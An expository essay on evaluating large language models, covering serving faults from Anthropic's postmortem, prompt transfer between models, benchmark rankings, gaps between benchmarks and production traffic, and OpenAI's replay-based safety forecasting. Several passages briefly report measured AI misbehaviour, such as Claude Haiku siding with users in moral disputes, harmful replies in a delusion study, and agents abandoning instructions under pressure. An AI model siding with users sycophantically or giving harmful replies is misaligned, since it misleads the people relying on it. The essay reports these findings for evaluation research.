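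Zhu and Zhang's experiment shows that load can produce instability of the size seen at the four providers, on one model and one server. They don't conclude that batching caused the providers' instability. The providers don't reveal their batch sizes, kernels or deployment changes, so an outsider can't tell these causes apart. The kernels on the test server were supposed to cancel the effect of batch size. Since load still mattered, either something on that server didn't work as intended or there was another cause.

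A practical remedy is to combine several rankings into one. In the researchers' simulation, two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each was based on three calls, and 98% of the time when each was based on five.

### Silent updates and three faults at Anthropic

The model behind a name can also change. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of OpenAI's models released months apart and found that their behaviour had shifted. Customers can now often request a dated version. Zhu and Zhang found that dated names reliably led to the stated version, whereas a provider can point an undated name at a new model or retire it. However, a dated name fixes only the weights, and the provider can still change the software that runs them.

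Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how three faults in that software made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users were affected far more than average. The problem was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

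The second fault started on 25 August on Google-designed chips called TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine.

The third was an error in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

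Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all missed the faults. Anthropic says its benchmarks were noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final answer could still be right. It also says that the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to connect, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

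### What repeated measurement can detect

A better testing schedule could have caught the fault in Anthropic's account during the hour when it affected 16% of requests, but probably not when it affected 0.8%. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly, and the fault turns the answers to half of the affected requests from right to wrong. When the fault affects 0.8% of requests, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 90,000 questions before the fault begins and as many after. When it affects 16%, accuracy falls by eight points, and about 300 questions before the fault and 300 during the bad hour are enough. A small test run every hour could therefore catch the larger drop, but a large monthly test would probably miss it.

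Some faults are easier to find by looking for their symptoms, such as a stray Thai word in an English reply, which can be detected without statistics. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

*Token Arena* uses a schedule that is workable for outside evaluators. Gao and colleagues test speed and errors every five minutes, run a small set of quality tests daily, and run the full set weekly. The frequent tests can reveal queues and daily cycles in latency, and the daily tests can reveal a large drop in quality. Detecting a smaller difference between regions, such as two points at around 90% accuracy, takes roughly 3,800 questions per region, or fewer if both regions get the same questions. The evaluator should alternate between regions so that a busy hour affects both equally, and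 avoid global deployments, which may answer both sets of requests from the same place.

Repeats within a day are as important as repeats between days. Without them, Zhu and Zhang could have attributed their 22 changed rankings to an overnight update. Even a well-designed schedule of repeats will usually show only that something changed and roughly when. Anthropic could inspect its own servers, yet it took until 4 September to fix the routing fault that began on 5 August.

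## What carries over from one model to another

Customers who switch models often keep the prompt, retrieval settings and release gate they tuned on the old one, which assumes that results from one model apply to another. They may also choose the new model because it came first on a public benchmark, which assumes that models rank in the same order in the product as on the benchmark. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

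### Why more test items don't make up for having one model

Suppose a team tests a new prompt on 20,000 support tickets, and its current model's routing accuracy is six percentage points higher than with the old prompt. The team can be almost certain that the new prompt is better for this model. But it has tested only one model, and testing more tickets won't show how the gain varies between models.

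Psychologists have argued about the same problem for half a century. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised the statistics used in research on language, and Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to most of psychology. Suppose an experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs at random and compares people's responses to them. With enough participants, the difference between these nouns and these verbs may well be statistically significant, but another 40 words could give a significant difference in the opposite direction. The mistake is to treat the words as a fixed effect, as if they were the only ones of interest, and then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

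Yarkoni's main example is a replication study with over 2,000 participants at 31 sites. In one version of the experiment, people who described a criminal's face after watching a video were worse at recognising it later. The replication team called the effect robust, but every participant had watched the same video. Yarkoni argues that the study supports conclusions only about that video, that face and that line-up, because other videos might show no effect or the reverse. In a benchmark, the test items correspond to the participants and the model corresponds to the video.

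Ignoring this kind of variation can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments that used words. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate of common tests was at least ten times the intended rate.

For the support-ticket prompt, suppose the team tests *k* models on *n* tickets each, using different tickets for each model. The error in its estimate of the average gain across models in general has the variance

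σ²(models) / *k* + σ²(tickets) / (*n* × *k*)

Here σ(models) is how much the true gain varies from model to model, and σ(tickets) is how much the result varies from ticket to ticket. The standard errors below assume that σ(models) is 5 points and that the new prompt changes about a quarter of the grades, which makes σ(tickets) about 50 points.

| Test | Error for the models tested | Error for models in general |
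|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 200 tickets | 3.5 points | 6.1 points |
| 1 model, 20,000 tickets | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 models, 200 tickets each | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |

A thousand answers from five models therefore give a better estimate of the average gain than 20,000 answers from one model. A team with one model can't calculate the last column because it has no data on how much models differ.

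Even when the average gain is known, predicting the gain on one successor has an error of 5 points. Testing that successor on 200 tickets gives an error of 3.5 points, so once the new model is available, a small test on it predicts its gain better than any amount of testing on the old one.

The formula treats models as random draws from a population, which they aren't. A successor from the same company may resemble the old model more than a rival's model does, although gpt-5.2's low faithfulness under Maiorano's fixed prompt shows that this isn't guaranteed. A team that wants to know only about the model it runs can ignore the variation between models. Yarkoni makes the same allowance for psychology, where the error is drawing conclusions broader than the analysis supports.

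### Moving an optimised prompt

In prompt optimisation, a program tries many versions of a prompt on one model and keeps the version that scores best. Several recent experiments then tested that prompt, unchanged, on other models.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model usually helped other models solve chess puzzles. Of 49 transfers between models, 31 raised average accuracy, 16 (about a third) lowered it and two left it the same. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

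Gains from prompt optimisation also tend to shrink when the prompts are moved to another model. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Most of the optimised prompts still beat the originals, but generally by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse. Some shrinkage is expected, because the winning prompt's score is partly due to luck and its wording may suit only the source model.

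In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a system prompt optimised for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Although average accuracy changed little, the models gave a different answer than they did with their usual prompt on 9.6% of the questions.

A few transfers failed badly. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tested about 100 grammar-correction prompts per model. It scored the results with F0.5, which combines the share of corrections that are right with the share of errors found and gives more weight to the former. Qwen3-8B's own best prompt raised its score from 50.74 to 52.28, but the prompt optimised for Gemini cut it to 23.64 because the model then missed most of the errors. Batch size may also have contributed, since the paper tested Qwen3-8B's own prompt on batches of five, where the model performs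 best, and the Gemini prompt on batches of 15.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut a prompt's worked example down as far as possible for one model, then tested the shortened prompt on five others. The version made with gemma-2-9b-it worked on all five, which followed the required constraints 96.7% of the time on average, but the version made with Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five.

Prompts seem to transfer more easily from small models to large ones than the other way. The chess study cites earlier work that found this, and the Gemini prompt's failure on the much smaller Qwen3-8B fits the pattern. A plausible reason is that a small model needs every step spelled out, which does a larger model little harm, whereas a prompt written for a large model can leave steps out. The pattern has exceptions. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for separating the conversations in a group chat, using Qwen3.5-9B.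 On the slightly larger Gemma-4-12B, one kind of optimised prompt did at least as well as the original, but another, which had consistently helped Qwen, did worse in most configurations.

A prompt that transfers successfully can still mislead a team choosing between models. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt developed on a mid-tier model, Flash, raised the larger Pro model's score on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%. Flash itself scored 91% with that prompt. Flash may still not be the better model for the task, because nobody ran the same prompt search on Pro.

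### Retrieval settings, gates and agents

None of these experiments transferred a retrieval setting or a release gate from one model to another, but results for parts of a pipeline that don't involve the model should carry over exactly. If a search program finds a relevant passage for 64% of questions when it returns ten passages, it will still do so after the company changes the model that reads them, provided that the model doesn't write the search queries. However, the new model may be better or worse than the old one at picking out the relevant passage without being distracted by the other nine. The company can therefore keep its old measurements of the search, but it should test the number of passages again on the new model.

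A gate's code carries over to another model, but its threshold may not. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved an agent between three models and measured how often it still followed its instructions after being pressured to depart from them. The baseline rates were 97.1% with Gemma, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM, so a gate set at 95% on Gemma would block the other two. The gap between Gemma and GLM was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2), which means the agent failed more than twice as often with GLM (6.2% of cases) as with Gemma (2.9%). The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

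Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, so that one model has to continue from what another wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes the effect of switching from model A to model B as a sum:

effect(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε(A, B)

The effect of switching from model A to model B can be written as μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε, where μ is the average effect of switching, α(A) is the influence of the conversation that A leaves behind, β(B) is how well B handles text from other models, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain for that pair. If ε were always zero, an evaluator could test each model with a few partners and predict every other combination. The study found pairs for which ε was not zero, so a company planning a particular switch should test that pair.

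### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has argued that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring their performance. In the essay "The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks", Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Rankings can carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracies don't, even when the datasets are similar.

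The evidence for this comes from image classification, where a model has to name the main object in a photograph. The field's central benchmark in the 2010s was ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the sampling error of about one point, yet the models stayed in almost the same order. A straight line described the relationship well:

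new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones. As long as the line relating new scores to old ones slopes upward, the models keep the same ranking, however far their scores drop.

The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test images than the older ones did. If a decade of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they got almost exactly the original accuracies back.

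A close copy of ImageNet might be expected to preserve its model rankings. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether the rankings also hold on a dataset made as different as possible, with the same number of classes and images per class. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 unrelated classes that don't appear in ImageNet, collected pictures from the web by matching captions, and used no human labellers. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order.

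In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every model design on the new data and showed that a design that does better on one dataset also does better on another. This doesn't establish that rankings of finished models transfer, and a finished model is what a company gets when it buys access to an LLM. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their result to scores used as measures of a model's capabilities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise finds ImageNet rankings a sounder basis for inference than absolute error rates, and cites their argument that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress.

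### Rankings of language models

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the idea on 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement was only slightly higher between the two mathematics benchmarks, at 0.55, despite their similar subjects. The order of models within the same family also changed between benchmarks.

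Zhang and colleagues blame unequal preparation, meaning that some developers train their models on more material that resembles the benchmark's task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, because the data needn't contain the test questions, but it still distorts comparisons. Hardt's essay compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam.

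Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same examples from each benchmark's task before testing it, so that all the models were equally prepared. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means 88% of pairs of models kept their order from one benchmark to another, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no training examples and that brought the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

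The higher figure is relevant to a company that will fine-tune whichever model it chooses. Most of Hardt's case for LLM rankings depends on fine-tuning. A company that will use a model as released, with only a prompt, should expect something closer to 0.52. The unequal preparation doesn't distort the comparison for that company, because it benefits if a model has already been trained on its task. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the figures for today's leading models may differ.

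Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks, using results that include leading models. The median was 0.73 (its methodology notes mention 15 benchmarks and call the figure an average). It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These are Spearman correlations, which can't be compared directly with Kendall's τ.

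Epoch AI points out that some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, which makes their correlations weak evidence. With so few models, the correlation can be 0.7 even when the best model on the first benchmark comes third on the second. Putting five models in random order gives a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

The range of model release dates also affects how strongly benchmarks correlate. One benchmark in the collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the right order. Benchmarks that include both old and new models therefore tend to correlate strongly, even if they rank the current leaders differently.

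### Two close candidates

A company usually chooses between a few models that all do well. To see how little a high correlation helps, suppose that every model scores 10 points lower in production than on the test, plus or minus an amount of its own with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the test scores are widely spread, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their correlation with the production scores is

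20 / √(20² + 3²) = 0.99

Among the leading models, the standard deviation of the test scores might be only 3 points, and the same calculation then gives 3 / √(3² + 3²) = 0.71. The test and the product are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the range of models.

The chance of choosing the wrong model changes much more. If the individual deviations follow a normal distribution, two models 20 points apart on the test will swap places in production about once in a million cases, while two models 2 points apart will swap about one time in three.

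The top ImageNet models changed order on Recht and colleagues' new test set. The model that led on the old test set, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the fourth-place model, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, to one decimal place, so the result gives no good reason to prefer either. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the five models that kept their order on most inference backends were mostly far apart in score to begin with.

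### When a ranking is enough

In this invented example, a company has test scores for six models and could use the models in either of two services. The figures are success rates.

| Model | Public test | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 93% | 62% |
| B | 88% | 95% | 66% |
| C | 75% | 84% | 50% |
| D | 62% | 73% | 41% |
| E | 48% | 60% | 30% |
| F | 31% | 45% | 17% |

The rank correlation between the test and each service is 0.94, but the test puts the wrong model first. The two services rank the models identically, so their correlation is 1, but model B fails on 5% of requests in one service and 34% in the other. At 10,000 requests per service, that is 500 failures a day in the first and 3,400 in the second.

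A ranking is enough if the company has to use one of the models anyway and they cost about the same. Choosing A over B would then be a fairly small mistake, of two to four points, and the test would have ruled out D, E and F. A ranking is also often enough for researchers who want to know whether a new design improves on an old one.

If the better model costs more, the company also needs to know how much better it is. Suppose B costs $600 a day more than A, and each failure costs $2 to fix. B has to prevent 300 more failures a day than A to pay for itself. It prevents 200 more in the first service and 400 more in the second, so the company should buy A for the first and B for the second, even though B ranks first in both.

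Some decisions depend on the failure rate itself. A company can't tell from a ranking whether any of the models is good enough to launch, how many staff it needs to handle the failures, or whether it can promise customers 95% accuracy. It also can't tell whether a model stays within a limit on harmful replies, because the safest of six models may still exceed it.

If a company already runs one of the ranked models, the ranking can at least put an upper bound on a successor's failure rate. If the current model fails on 5% of live requests, and the successor really is better on the same traffic, the successor will fail on less than 5%. To predict the actual rate, the company would need to fit a line like Recht and colleagues' for its own product, which requires production results from several models.

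## How benchmark questions differ from real requests

A company can test the right model with its own prompt and endpoint but still use questions that its customers would never ask. Any difference between test inputs and real inputs is a distribution shift. For example, real requests may cover other topics or leave out information that a benchmark question would include.

### What users send

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests described only the bug or the wanted feature, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The other benchmark problems also gave information such as the behaviour the user expected or the steps to reproduce the bug. Comparing lengths would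 miss most of this difference, because real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not much less than the average of 1,672 for whichever of four coding benchmarks had the shortest problems.

Real search requests can be much shorter than benchmark questions. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), half of 1,000 real queries to a live Danish document-search system had five words or fewer, and only 21% were well-formed sentences. Short queries are often ambiguous. Someone who types "parking" into a council's website may want a permit, a price or a way to contest a fine.

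The language of a question can also affect whether an AI service answers it. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. When asked voting questions in Spanish, the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

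The questions people ask and the right answers can also change over time. The answer to "Can I still register to vote?" changes once the deadline passes, and after the election people ask who won. Gardner's organisation, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, planned new question sets for the final week before the vote and for the period after it.

Most benchmark items also stand alone, whereas a conversation has several turns. A user's third message might be "now do the same for the other one", which means nothing without the first two. If the model made a mistake in its first reply, it bases its next reply on text that includes that mistake.

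### A changed mix of requests

Some of these differences change how often each kind of request occurs, and an evaluator can correct for them using existing test results. Others change how often the model succeeds at a given kind of request, and the evaluator needs new tests to account for those.

In this invented example, only the mix changes:

| Slice | Share of benchmark | Share of production | Success rate | Weight |
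|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 40% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Long | 15% | 35% | 80% | 2.33 |
| Multilingual | 5% | 25% | 60% | 5 |

Benchmark score = 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 91%

Production rate = 0.40 × 95% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 81%

The model handles each kind of request as well in production as in the test. Its success rate is ten points lower in production because users send more of the requests it often gets wrong.

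The last column of the table holds importance weights. Each weight is the slice's share of production divided by its share of the benchmark, so a multilingual item counts five times and a short one half. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the 800 short items then count as 400, the 150 long ones as 350 and the 50 multilingual ones as 250. If the model gets 760, 120 and 30 of them right, the weighted score is

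(0.5 × 760 + 2.33 × 120 + 5 × 30) / 1,000 = 81%

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this correction for benchmarks that report a score for each subject, using production shares estimated from usage logs. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) instead calculates a weight for every prompt, using neural networks to estimate how probable the prompt is in the old test and in the new one, so nobody has to define the slices by hand.

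Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few items now carry much of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The 1,000 weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 800 × 0.25 + 150 × 5.44 + 50 × 25 = 2,267. The effective size is therefore 1,000² / 2,267, or about 441.

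The formula assumes that grades vary equally in every slice, so it slightly understates the margin of error here. A direct calculation gives a 95% margin of about ±4.1 points, whereas 441 equally weighted items would give ±3.7. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 50 multilingual items. Adding 150 multilingual items would cut the margin to ±2.9 points, while adding 1,000 short items would leave it at ±4.1.

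A different mix of requests can also change which model is best. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, tested small models that sort incoming requests by type, so that a service can pass each one to a suitable larger model. On a test with ten requests of each of six types, Qwen-2.5-3B sorted 78% correctly and Phi-3.5-mini 72%. But Phi did better on the four types that involve plain coding or reasoning, averaging 90% to Qwen's 80%. Qwen's overall lead came from the two hybrid types, which cover autonomous tasks and mixed creative work, where it averaged 75% and Phi 35%.

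Hybrid requests made up a third of this test. If they made up less than a fifth of production traffic, and average accuracy on hybrid and other requests stayed the same, Phi would come first. That threshold is very uncertain, because the test had only ten requests per type and the overall difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant. A service would need to know its own mix of requests before choosing a model on accuracy. The choice on speed was clearer, since Phi took more than five times as long.

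### When weighting gives the wrong answer

Weighting works only if every production slice appears in the test and each slice has the same success rate in the test as in production.

Suppose that 10% of production requests include a screenshot but none of the test questions do. The weight for requests with screenshots would be 10% divided by zero, which is undefined. An evaluator who ignores these requests will report a success rate of 81%, but this describes only the other 90% of requests. The success rate across all requests could be anything from 73%, if the model fails on every request with a screenshot, to 83%, if it succeeds on all of them.

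A slice with very few test items is almost as bad. If only two of the 1,000 items were multilingual, each would have a weight of 125, and one wrong answer would lower the estimate by 12.5 points.

Now suppose that every slice is present, but the long requests in production are messier than those in the test, with pasted error logs and missing details. The model succeeds on 65% of them instead of 80%. The production rate is then 0.40 × 95% + 0.35 × 65% + 0.25 × 60% = 75.75%, and the weighted estimate is still 81%. In the notation from the start, the gap between M (the expected score on benchmark-like questions) and P (the production rate) has two parts:

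M − P = sum of (test share − production share) × test rate + sum of production share × (test rate − production rate)

Here, the change in mix accounts for 10 points and the change in success rate for 5.25. Weighting removes only the 10 points, and the test data contain no evidence of the other 5.25.

Kim and colleagues measured this second kind of change. They took 381 coding tasks from the two SWE-bench collections and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each problem in a developer's casual style, keeping only the kinds of information that real requests usually contain. The code and the correct fix stayed the same. The success rates of seven models fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, averaging 6.4.

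Weighting DeepSeek V4 Pro's benchmark results by the exact production shares of bug fixes and feature requests would still have overestimated its performance on the realistic versions. It solved 59.4% of the bug fixes and 48.3% of the feature requests in the original problems, so any weighted average lies between those figures. On the realistic versions, it solved 45.9% of all tasks, which is below both.

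Missing information caused most of the drop. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and giving the motivation raised it on feature requests by up to 7 points. Including steps to reproduce the bug did not measurably help, and the casual style had only small effects. The ranking changed a little: MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second, though the scores around it were close. The experiment may overstate the loss in real use, because a developer whose agent misunderstands a request can explain it again in the next message.

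### User history

ChatGPT and Gemini can personalise their replies using stored facts about a user or the user's past activity. Benchmarks normally call a stateless model, which has no memory of earlier exchanges, through the API, the interface a provider offers to other people's programs.

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 prompts into their own logged-in accounts and copied back the replies. For comparison, they sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

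Replies to logged-in users varied more than replies to stateless calls for all nine requests for recommendations. When the prompt asked for five companies, replies to stateless calls included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for logged-in users. On one medical question from MMLU, replies to different users included all four possible answers. However, the researchers had picked benchmark questions whose answers already varied, so this part of the study can't show how much accuracy would fall across a whole benchmark.

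To study accuracy, Wang, Ho and Koyejo gave the models 514 MMLU questions with material about ten simulated users. Some versions included earlier conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and others included a short profile of the user. Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any stateless run. On 23% of the questions, adding conversations led GPT-4o mini to give an answer that had not appeared in ten stateless runs. Another ten stateless runs would also have produced some new answers, so the conversations account for only part of that figure.

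The variation between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the leaderboard. That would happen only if personalisation affected the leading models differently, and the researchers didn't test the top two.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

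Compared with an API call, a logged-in session adds the user's history and the consumer product's hidden instructions, and it may also add search tools or safety filters. Some of the variety that Wang, Ho and Koyejo found may therefore come from the product rather than from personalisation.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems with their APIs on nine benchmarks. To exclude the effect of user history, the researchers opened new accounts, switched memory off and started a new chat for every question. They also disabled tools where they could and sent each prompt to the chatbot and the API within seconds of each other. The API still scored 3.4 points higher on average.

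Some differences were much larger than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the product than through the API on a test of whether a model sides with the user in a moral dispute whichever way the story is told. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the product (90.8% to 93.9%). As in the comparison of close candidates above, rankings were consistent where scores were far apart. The rank correlation between API and product was 0.96 on a knowledge test with scores from 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%.

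Changing the API settings didn't close the accuracy gap between the API and the product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the product's hidden instructions to the API requests. Repeated API answers then became about as inconsistent as the product's, but the average absolute difference in accuracy only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The providers may also run slightly different models in the API and the product, which outsiders can't check.

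The gap between API and product results varies in direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from every API score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, which referred users to help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. The sources behind an answer can also change. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's shopping recommendations relied mostly on editorial and review sites in the product, and shifted towards manufacturers and brands in the API.

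The election test led to a public dispute over this difference. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Gardner puts the rate at one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, November 2026). The testers said they got comparable results on the web.

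Anthropic's explanation has a precedent. Before the 2024 election, the company told Proof News, for *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, that it would add election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and the API later. But if the web results were comparable to the API results, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Comparing error rates for the same questions, asked on the same days through the chatbot and the API, would show whether the safeguards make a difference.

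Anthropic tested Claude on 600 prompts based on how people talk to it about elections. According to the company's *election safeguards update*, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Half the prompts were harmful requests that Claude should decline, and half were legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. The test measured whether Claude followed the usage policy, so a model could get a near-perfect score and still give voters the wrong deadline.

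### Synthetic traffic and production data

A company that has few real requests, or can't use them for privacy reasons, can test with synthetic traffic, meaning requests that its staff or a model made up. Johnson and Lee did this in a second experiment, with 400 sessions for each model, all reusing the 60 requests from their first test. Because they set the temperature to zero, they expected a repeated request to get the same classification each time, so they put the effective sample size for accuracy at 60. At that size, Qwen's accuracy of 79.3% has a margin of about ±10 points, compared with ±4 for 400 independent requests.

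The repeats did provide new information about speed, since each request had its own response time. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest accuracy, at 83.0%, but its p95 latency of 2.3 seconds exceeded the 2-second limit that Johnson and Lee had set in advance. Qwen's accuracy was almost the same as the 78.3% in the first test. This is weak evidence of how it would handle other people's requests, because both tests used the same 60 requests, all written and labelled by one person.

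New requests written by a model may not resemble what users send. For *The Coverage Illusion*, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated a set of Danish keyword queries that averaged 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real queries. But only 0.2% of the generated queries were single words, which give a search program the least information, compared with 8.8% of the real ones.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) used a model to make detailed research questions vaguer, then showed GPT-4o pairs of vague questions, one from a real user and one from the model, and asked which was which. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing, so the imitations were hard to spot, at least for GPT-4o. An evaluator would still need to compare success rates on the real and imitation questions, since two questions can look alike without being equally hard.

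GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a problem that arises with production data. GitHub scans code for passwords and access keys that developers have published by mistake, and it wanted an LLM to filter out false alarms. In real code, the suspicious string often sits near others that look like keys, and the model sometimes gave a plausible explanation about the wrong one. A test with only one string per item would have missed these errors, so GitHub included the surrounding code.

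GitHub also had records of how developers handled past alerts, but a closed alert isn't necessarily a false alarm. The developer may have replaced the key, accepted the risk or closed the alert just to get on with other work. If an evaluator counted every closed alert as a false alarm, a model would score higher for hiding real leaks. GitHub reviewed important and ambiguous cases by hand, and used synthetic examples only to fill gaps, such as unusual formatting.

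The final system produced 95% fewer false alarms on the offline test set, and the share of real secrets it caught stayed within a limit GitHub had set beforehand. GitHub considered this enough evidence to begin an online experiment, but did not predict that false alarms would also fall by 95% in production.

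## Predicting production behaviour by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chat service can test a new model on its users' real requests instead of imitating them. OpenAI does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, using a method called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted the failures. After the successor's release, they counted failures in its real conversations and compared the two rates.

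### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to recommend a hotel, got an answer, and then asked whether the hotel was near the station. The researchers keep the conversation up to and including that second question and remove everything after it. They call the part they keep the prefix. The candidate model receives the prefix in a copy of the live product's setup and writes a new reply.

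The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic, so a kind of request that makes up 3% of traffic is also about 3% of the test. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The researchers then fix a grading prompt for each kind on the list, and an LLM judge (GPT-5 Thinking in these experiments) applies it to the last reply. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After the release, the same judge applies the same prompts to real replies.

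Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X's replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations. They used 5.4 → 5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour because GPT-5.2 was the previous model in their study.

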